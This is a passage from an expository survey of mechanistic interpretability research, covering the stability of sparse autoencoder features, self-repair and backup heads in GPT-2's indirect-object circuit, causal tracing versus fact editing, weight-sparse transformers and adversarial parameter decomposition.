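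Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. These latents were harder to describe on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well (a score of 0.865), but the latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run evidently misses some patterns that people would find meaningful.

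Longer training increased the overlap, as one would expect if the SAEs were simply undertrained. But larger dictionaries overlapped less, and so did dictionaries with more latents active at once. If extra latents let an SAE find more of a fixed list of features, one might have expected more overlap.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, training 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. For each latent, they counted how many of the other runs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable, 10% were unstable, and the average latent reappeared in roughly three quarters of the runs. This result is more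 encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, though the models, layers and dictionary sizes differ.

The unstable latents also mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words ("substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents). Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for the difference in frequency, but removing the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions.

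With further training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The design of the SAE had a larger effect. The JumpReLU design in the table learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| SAE design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
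| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |

A correct dictionary should be stable between seeds, but the ReLU design's greater stability doesn't show that it finds the true features, because a method with a strong bias can arrive at the same wrong answer every time. TopK is the least stable design here, yet in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues it was the only one that recovered nearly all the known features when they were equally common.

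Stability carries some information about the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, while automated interpretability scores could remain high. They also pooled the latents from many runs, kept those that recurred most often, and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, so a dictionary can be stable and still reconstruct well.

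### Changing the size of the dictionary

A definite set of features should also stay the same when the dictionary size changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity using eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

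To test whether a smaller SAE's dictionary was complete, the researchers added latents to it from a larger SAE. If the reconstruction improves, the latent supplies information that the small dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the latent duplicates information already there, and the researchers can instead use it to replace its counterparts. Both kinds of latent appeared at every step from 768 latents to 12,288. On GPT-2, latents whose best match in the smaller dictionary had a similarity below 0.7 tended to supply new information. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete and did not just describe the right features too coarsely.

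Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE broke many latents into combinations that made sense. For instance, a latent for Einstein decomposed into directions including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The components resembled latents in smaller dictionaries.

The training objective is partly responsible. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, but a larger one can use nine, one for each combination. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and have length 1, and a blue square activates each with strength 1. Two separate latents then have a total sparsity penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single latent of length 1 pointing halfway between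 them reconstructs the activation equally well with a strength of $\sqrt2$, so its penalty is about 1.41. The larger dictionary is therefore sparser, even though the network has only six features.

So the blue-square latent describes this network poorly, but it isn't evidence that the network lacks definite features. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Their results are more direct evidence against the hope of finding such units by training ever larger SAEs, because larger SAEs add both features that smaller ones missed and unwanted combinations of features.

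### One direction that dominates the activations

Transformers often produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along a single direction, the first principal component. They trained TopK SAEs on ten language models, usually at the middle layer, with four times as many latents as dimensions and 64 latents active at once.

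Researchers ranked the latents by how much the model's predictions suffered when they removed each one from the reconstruction. The top-ranked latents were less likely than random ones to have a match in another run, though one would expect them to be the easiest to find again. In GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B and three Pythia models, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 had no match on average, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

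A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the dominant direction is $(1, 0)$ and an activation is $(10, 0)$. One latent pointing along $(1, 0)$ can rebuild it with strength 10, but so can two slanted latents, each with strength 10:

$$10\left(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right) + 10\left(\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right) = (10,\ 0)$$

The two latents contribute $(5,\ 8.66)$ and $(5,\ -8.66)$, which sum to $(10,\ 0)$ because the sideways parts cancel. Infinitely many such combinations exist, and TopK limits how many latents are active without penalising their strengths, so the starting weights determine which combination a run learns. Removing one of the two latents leaves $(5,\ \pm 8.66)$, which has a large error in a direction where the activation was zero. The removed latent looks very important because it was cancelling the other latent's sideways part.

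A penalty on total strength should favour the single latent, whose total is 10, over the pair, whose total is 20. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also raised the share, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the models with this problem.

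These findings need not contradict Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that stable latents matter more. The slanted latents are concentrated at the top of a ranking, but they make up only about 1% of a dictionary and so hardly affect a random sample. Because they are so few, the dominant direction cannot explain why the other latents are unstable. Even after that direction was removed, only 44–68% of all latents in a dictionary recurred.

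### What the reconstruction leaves out

Massive activations also distort the usual measure of how complete a dictionary is. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but they missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If a fraction $w$ of the variance lies along that direction and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{error outside the direction}}{\text{reported error}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

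where both errors are fractions of the variance concerned. For Qwen, the ratio is about 890. Several public collections are much less affected, including Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, where the median ratio is between 1.02 and 1.05. Normalising activations or leaving out the extreme ones before training removes most of the distortion. What remains is still substantial: across the models Delisle and Tan measured, their standard SAEs left 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

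*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) showed that a linear function of the original activation can predict much of an SAE's error, so this remainder is not just noise. A dictionary that lacked some of the layer's linear features would leave a predictable error, because a linear map could estimate the missing features from the activation. But an SAE that consistently made its reconstructions too small would also leave a predictable error. The result therefore doesn't establish that the error's structure consists of more sparse features.

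### Assumptions built into each design

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that an SAE can isolate only certain concepts, because the encoder determines the region of activation space in which each latent is active. In a ReLU SAE, latent $i$ is active wherever $e_i \cdot h + c_i > 0$, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The latent can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. JumpReLU has the same limitation. In a TopK SAE, a latent's pre-activation must also be among the $k$ largest, so the region where the latent is active is a set of pyramid-shaped wedges. This suits concepts that differ in angle. But TopK activates the same number of latents on every input, as though every concept needed the same number of dimensions.

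| Design | A latent can isolate a concept if | Concepts with different numbers of dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | A flat boundary separates it from the others | Can adapt |
| TopK | It differs from the others in angle | Cannot adapt |
| SpaDE | It lies at a distance from the others | Can adapt |

SpaDE is Hindupur and colleagues' own design. Each latent's strength depends on how close an activation is to a stored point. The strengths always add up to the same total, which can be spread over a few latents or many.

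The researchers tested these predictions on clusters of artificial points, each representing a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters near the origin, where no straight line could isolate them, and others farther out. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent is active on every point in a concept's cluster and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but never above 0.5 on an inner one, while SpaDE scored 1 on both. Another test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, each occupying between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of active latents exceeded the cluster's dimension.

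Hindupur and colleagues then ran tests with DINOv2, a vision model, on photographs from ten classes. SpaDE had the most specific latents for every class, with perfect scores on four. But SpaDE makes an assumption too, that distance separates concepts, and all the concepts tested were mutually exclusive. Features in a language model usually occur together, so it is unclear how well the advantage would carry over.

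Two designs could each produce a consistent dictionary across random seeds and still disagree with each other, because each finds the concepts that fit its own geometry. Dictionaries would therefore have to agree across designs as well as seeds to show that a network has a definite set of features.

### Three explanations

The most conservative explanation is that the features exist, each with its own direction, and that training fails to find them. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give this a theoretical basis in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They assume that the features are linear, sparse and in superposition, and prove that an SAE with one latent per feature then has almost no reconstruction error. But training can get stuck before reaching that solution. Suppose there are two features and two latents, and only one latent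 can be active at a time. If the first latent responds more strongly than the second to both features, it learns a compromise between them. The second is never active, so it receives no training signal. Which features get merged would depend on the starting weights.

This account fits the benefits of longer training and the repair of the top-ranked latents. It fits less well with the plateau at 8%, although training can get stuck in a poor solution however long it runs. There are also limits that no optimiser can overcome. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that reconstruction alone cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data.

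Alternatively, some of the units may be subspaces that SAEs divide differently in each run. Bhalla and colleagues expect this for circles and other manifolds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents in their GPT-2 dictionaries were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also accounted well for another run's unstable latents, so the space they occupied stayed much the same.

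That space is large, however, with an effective dimension of 59–65% of GPT-2's 768, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. A random subspace of that size would contain around 60% of the variance of evenly spread directions. Finding a space this large is very different from finding a small, meaningful unit such as the plane that holds the days of the week.

Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data make the interpretation harder still. They placed 80 features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly on every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As in GPT-2, the SAEs reproduced the plane but not the individual latents within it. Yet the plane did contain 20 definite features, each with its own direction, so a stable subspace with unstable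 latents is compatible with both explanations.

The remaining possibility is that there is no definite set of features to find. Paulo and Belrose lean toward this view, and suggest treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide activation space into categories, which can always be divided further. The best evidence for this view is that dictionaries disagree more as they get larger. But the blue-square example shows that an SAE can keep producing finer categories even when the network has only six features, so this evidence is far from decisive.

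To separate the three, researchers would need to vary the seed, dictionary size and design together, and match small groups of latents as well as single ones.

| Explanation | What should recur across seeds, sizes and designs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training is poor | Single latents, increasingly so as methods improve | Single latents still differ when the method reliably recovers known features from comparable artificial data |
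| The units are subspaces | Small groups of latents that span the same few dimensions | The groups differ too, or single latents converge |
| There is no definite set | Only what a shared design imposes | Latents or small groups converge across very different designs |

The control with artificial data is essential, because without it any failure to converge could be due to the method. Convergence would also need checking, since two designs might share a bias. If the same group recurred everywhere, researchers could swap its values between inputs, as they did with the weekday circle, and see whether the model's answers changed as predicted. The published comparisons cover only parts of this test. Paulo and Belrose varied the seed, size and design but matched single latents, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared whole subspaces, mainly between TopK dictionaries of one size. The answer may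 also differ between latents in a single layer. Half the latents in GPT-2 recur on almost every run, and the other half could include badly trained latents, fragments of subspaces and arbitrary divisions.

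## Removing attention heads from GPT-2: how local is computation?

Locality concerns which parts of a network do the computing. Researchers have tested it most thoroughly on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Sutter and colleagues could match the algorithm for this task even to networks with random weights. The evidence on locality comes instead from removing parts of a trained model and seeing what it can no longer do.

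### Tracing the circuit backwards

GPT-2 small scores "Mary" above "John" in 99.3% of these sentences, by an average margin of 3.56 logits. A margin of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". A simple algorithm could do this task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads responsible. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component, whereas path patching changes it only for a chosen receiver. For each sentence, they wrote a second version with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. They ran the model on the original, replaced what one head sent directly to the output with what it sent on the second version, and recorded how far the margin fell. It fell a lot for three heads in layers 9 and 10, which attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend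 to. The researchers then looked for the heads that influence where these three attend, then for the heads that feed into those, and so on back towards the input.

| Class of heads | Attention | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | From the word after the first "John" to "John" | Records which word came before |
| Duplicate token | From the second "John" to the first | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
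| Induction | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Gives the same signal, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | From the last word to the second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | From the last word to "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | From the last word to "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
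| Backup name mover | Varies | Raises the score of "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

The full circuit has 26 heads. When the researchers replaced the output of all other heads with averages, 87% of the margin remained. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, as the circuit suggests, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause more errors. Adding one raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while adding a sentence that repeated "John" lowered it to 0.4%.

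Whether this circuit is small depends on what one counts. It includes 18% of the model's heads but only 1.1% of the head-position pairs, because each head matters at only a few token positions. Wang and colleagues also left every MLP in place. Removing any one MLP after the first did not stop the model from doing the task, but removing all of them did. The circuit therefore explains how information about names moves between words, but not where the rest of the computation happens.

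### Heads that compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%, because eight other heads made up most of the loss. This effect, called self-repair, makes ablation an unreliable measure of a head's importance. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the margin, and a backup head adds 2.5 only when the name mover is missing. Removing the name mover lowers the margin by 0.5 and removing the backup changes nothing, but removing both lowers it by 3. A researcher who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither mattered much.

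Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, in which the circuit's margin should stay close to the full model's when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed for randomly chosen sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

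They suspected dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that attention layers compensate for each other even in models trained without dropout, so it can't be the only cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributed part of the effect to normalisation, which scales up the remaining contributions to the residual stream when one is removed.

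These early studies found backups by removing something and noting which parts changed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a general method in July 2026. The researcher supplies a set $S$ of main components, and every other head $u$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

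where $z_M$ stands for the model's output scores after the removal of the set $M$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in them. The first term is the effect of removing $u$ once $S$ is gone, and the second is its effect in the intact model. If we measure the effects by the margin, the backup in the example above scores 2.5 − 0 = 2.5. A head that matters equally in both situations scores zero.

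With the three name movers as $S$, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time. The best method that examined only the intact model did so 67% of the time. Gong and colleagues also tried other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and with these as $S$ the method identified the backups no better than chance. Its rankings therefore depend on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage the removal does.

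Removing the name movers reduced the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise compensated for the removal, the researchers removed the name movers but fixed the outputs of eight other heads at their values in the intact model. This reduced the margin by a further 0.57 when the eight were the known backups, 0.90 when they were the method's top eight, and 0.27 when they were chosen at random, though the random results varied widely. Normalisation explains little of the known backups' growth in importance, since about 80% of it remained when the normalisation scale was fixed.

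Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Incompleteness here is the difference between how far the margin falls in the full model and in the circuit when the name movers are removed. This test covers only that removal, whereas Wang and colleagues searched many removals for the worst one, so it doesn't show that the circuit is now complete. The evidence from other tasks is weaker. The scores agreed with independently measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other models, the selected heads completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they beat the next most active induction heads, a stronger comparison, in only five.

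Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one attribute. In each model, they found one or two neurons with a large influence on the verdict, and set them to a range of values. Let $\lambda = 1$ be a neuron's normal value, $\lambda = -1$ its value on the other statement of the pair, and $\lambda = 0$ the midpoint. The contribution of a later component $r$ then followed a straight line:

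$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$. The component contributes 0 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is gone and 2 when it is reversed. It follows the same rule throughout, though it looks like a dormant backup that switches on. A component that did switch on would stay flat up to some point and then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those sloped in the compensating direction. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads within reach of the intervention behaved the same way. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well. Either way, ablation measures a component's contribution minus any compensation its removal causes in other components.

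Their experiment also supports locality. Swapping one neuron in Llama 3 8B, or two in each of the other models, reduced the verdict margin by 53–57%. Swapping every activation would reverse the margin, a change of 200%, so one or two neurons out of hundreds of thousands account for a little over a quarter of the possible change.

### Redundant or spread out?

Self-repair complicates the assumption that computation is local, but doesn't refute it. The table shows the share of performance that remains after each test in three imaginary networks of 100 parts.

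| Test | One part does the task | Two parts can each do it | All 100 contribute equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one contributing part | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| Remove two contributing parts | Not possible | 0% | 98% |
| Keep only one contributing part | 100% | 100% | 1% |

The redundant network in the middle column is still local, since a small part is enough for the task and removing two parts makes the network fail at it. Only the last network contradicts locality. The name movers resemble the redundant network. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group alone. If the work were spread evenly, the joint damage would equal that sum.

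The later MLPs are harder to classify. The model keeps working when any one of them is removed but not when all of them are, which would be true of both the second and the third network. Telling these two apart would require testing small groups of MLPs.

A computation can also be local but share its part of the network with other computations. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs reduced accuracy on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit did, because the circuits shared most of their components. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but varied much more within a task. Heads may be the wrong unit, since the pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found in a model's weights often span several heads.

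### Many circuits for one task

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is so small that they could list every possible circuit and run each one on its own. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly, and the neurons of each could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

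Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and tried to match them to the network. A network can compute XOR as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so a network that carries out one need not carry out the other. They tried just these two candidates and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect scores on interchange interventions, including matches for each algorithm.

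Some of this variety is probably trivial, since a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The median fell as networks learned more logic gates at once, up to about four, which gives some hope that language models, whose components serve many tasks, also have fewer explanations. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

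In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem on the IOI task. They trained a search procedure to choose which of GPT-2's roughly 32,500 connections to keep, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. Repeating the search produced 20 good circuits with less and less in common. One circuit had only three connections, and the search still found good circuits when the researchers ruled out any one of the three. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in the normal model and that computation is more distributed than circuit research assumes.

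Chen and colleagues' own figures make it doubtful that the two circuits are independent routes in normal use. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works only when most of the network is removed. Choosing among thousands of connections is also a kind of training, so the search may build routes that the intact model doesn't use. The test is also lenient, because a circuit passes if it ranks one name above another by any margin. Chen and colleagues have a strong case against the idea that a task has one true circuit, but a weaker case against locality, since a task that three connections can do doesn't need the whole network.

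Circuits can also look more different than they are. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models: after "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict "D". They extracted 75 circuits, each using words from one frequency band, ranging from common to rare. The circuits differed between bands, which could suggest a separate mechanism for rare words, but circuits from one band generally worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits.

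To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the tests distinguished the two. They also showed how a common shortcut inflates results. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, not just those the search selected. In the copying experiment, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

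Agreement on one task doesn't guarantee it on others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested 136 pairs of task variants, such as IOI with three people instead of two, and often found that a circuit from one variant failed on the other. For some pairs of IOI variants, in all three models tested, neither circuit worked on the other variant. Evidently, a change in wording can change which components the model uses, even when a change in word frequency does not. The model's confidence may matter too, since *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models, found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

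### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

Stored facts offer another test of locality, because a researcher can try to change them. Causal tracing is a way to find where a model holds a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token, over a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the probability returns:

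$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring layers 4 to 8 raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be one half. Researchers chose to edit facts in the early and middle MLPs because the average effects there were high. One method, ROME, changes a single MLP matrix so that the model gives a new answer, such as a false location.

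If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J gets right. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success across facts and layers, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

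This result is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation to predict from tracing. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came when they edited the model to give the right answer despite the noise, which is almost the same task as tracing.

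Tracing shows where information about the fact passes through the model, while editing shows where a change can override it. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, a large enough addition in one layer can outweigh the contributions of several others. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so.

The experiment undermines a popular way to confirm where a model stores a concept. Many studies had edited a component, seen the behaviour change, and taken this as support for the claim that the component stores the concept. But if an edit works almost anywhere, its success is weak evidence of where the concept was. The tracing results may well still be right about where the information is, and the experiment doesn't show that facts are spread over the whole network.

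Later editing methods change smaller parts of the model. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that editors guided by causal tracing often also change similar but unrelated facts. Its method selects individual neurons to edit. *SCAN* (2026) also selects parts smaller than a layer, and it outperformed earlier editors on almost every measure after 1,000 successive edits. Finer localisation may therefore be useful for editing, but a successful edit at this scale is no better proof that the fact is stored where the edit was made.

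### Training a model to be local

Researchers can also train a model to have local circuits, rather than look for them in an ordinary model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero throughout training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The researchers trained the models to predict Python code, then looked for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. They were enough to do the tasks on their own, and removing them severely damaged performance on the tasks.

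One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the second signal determines the closing mark.

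Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The same number of open brackets gives a lower average in a longer list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar algorithm.

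Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

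Other kinds of built-in structure carry a smaller penalty. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to pass its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts. The penalty was small and did not grow with scale. However, the concept layer sits between the transformer and its output, so it doesn't make the computation inside the transformer local.

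Sparse training shows that local circuits are possible, but not that ordinary models have them. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between them. They changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to output a single mark. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests used the same four-layer dense model, and changing its answer this way doesn't show that it computes the answer with an equally small circuit.

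## Splitting a model's weights instead of its activations

A network's activations reflect the text it is reading as well as what it has learned, so splitting them into features may turn up patterns in the text that the network never uses. Weight decomposition splits the weights instead, and researchers judge each piece by how the output changes when they remove it.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

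Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argued in 2025 that methods that study one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model, by which they mean the quantities that the model's later layers compute with.

Their simplest example is a network that receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$. In the data, the point $(x, y)$ always lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats $x$ and $y$ as unrelated. The curve still appears in the activations, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) will divide it into neat segments that play no part in what the network does. An SAE can also divide a useful curve in the wrong places. If the network represents most of the curve coarsely and a few crucial stretches finely, only the later layers show which stretches are crucial.

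Training an SAE to give sparse descriptions can mislead in the same way, as with the blue-square latent. The network may use combined features or separate ones for colour and shape, depending on which work better for its later layers.

Calculations that need several neurons leave a further kind of debris. Suppose an MLP has to square a number, and does so approximately with three neurons:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-2)$$

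This equals $x^2$ when $x$ is 0, 1, 2 or 3 and comes close in between. The next layer reads only the direction $(1, 2, 2)$. The direction $(0, 1, -1)$ also varies with $x$, but changing the activation along it doesn't affect the answer. Nothing in the training of an SAE on these three neurons favors the direction that the next layer reads. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a layer that runs tens of thousands of such calculations on overlapping neurons, where the unused directions would respond to related inputs and so look meaningful.

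Critics replied that researchers can check a feature afterwards by editing it and watching the output. This test would reveal that the network doesn't use the curve, but it would miss a latent that only lies close to a direction the network uses, because editing that latent would have roughly the right effect. Critics also doubted that the exact division into latents matters. If the latents for red squares and red circles cover everything red, together they show what the network does with redness. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same defence would work for raw neurons, which also contain all the information in some form. They conceded that their examples are not conclusive. The work on weekdays and line length supports the critics, because researchers found a structure in the activations first and then showed that the model used it.

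Weights have the opposite weakness, because a set of weights may separate A from B perfectly without showing what A and B are. A researcher who splits weights therefore still has to run the network on real inputs to learn what the pieces do.

### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

Bushnaq went on to help develop a method that splits weights directly. Bushnaq and colleagues call it adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple matrices:

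$$W = \Delta + \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of the incoming activation with $v_c$ and outputs $u_c$ scaled by the result. A matrix can be split into more of these terms than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training shrinks it to almost zero.

A second network looks at the model's activations and gives every part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. Training penalises importance, so the second network has to mark as many parts as it can as unnecessary. To test its judgement, the method runs the model with altered weights:

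$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

The method always keeps a part with importance 1 in full, but it can scale a part with importance 0 to any level from absent to fully present, depending on $r_c$. It treats the remainder as having importance 0 everywhere and scales it in the same way. The model should give nearly the same output as before for any values of $r_c$.

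Nobody can try every combination of values. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, the previous version of the method, drew them at random. VPD adds an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the values that damage the output most.

VPD requires that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, which is much stricter than requiring that the model still work when all of them are removed together. Suppose one part adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would count as unimportant under the weaker test. Removing only one changes the score by 5, so VPD has to count both as important. Similarly, a component and the backup that compensates for its loss cannot both count as unimportant.

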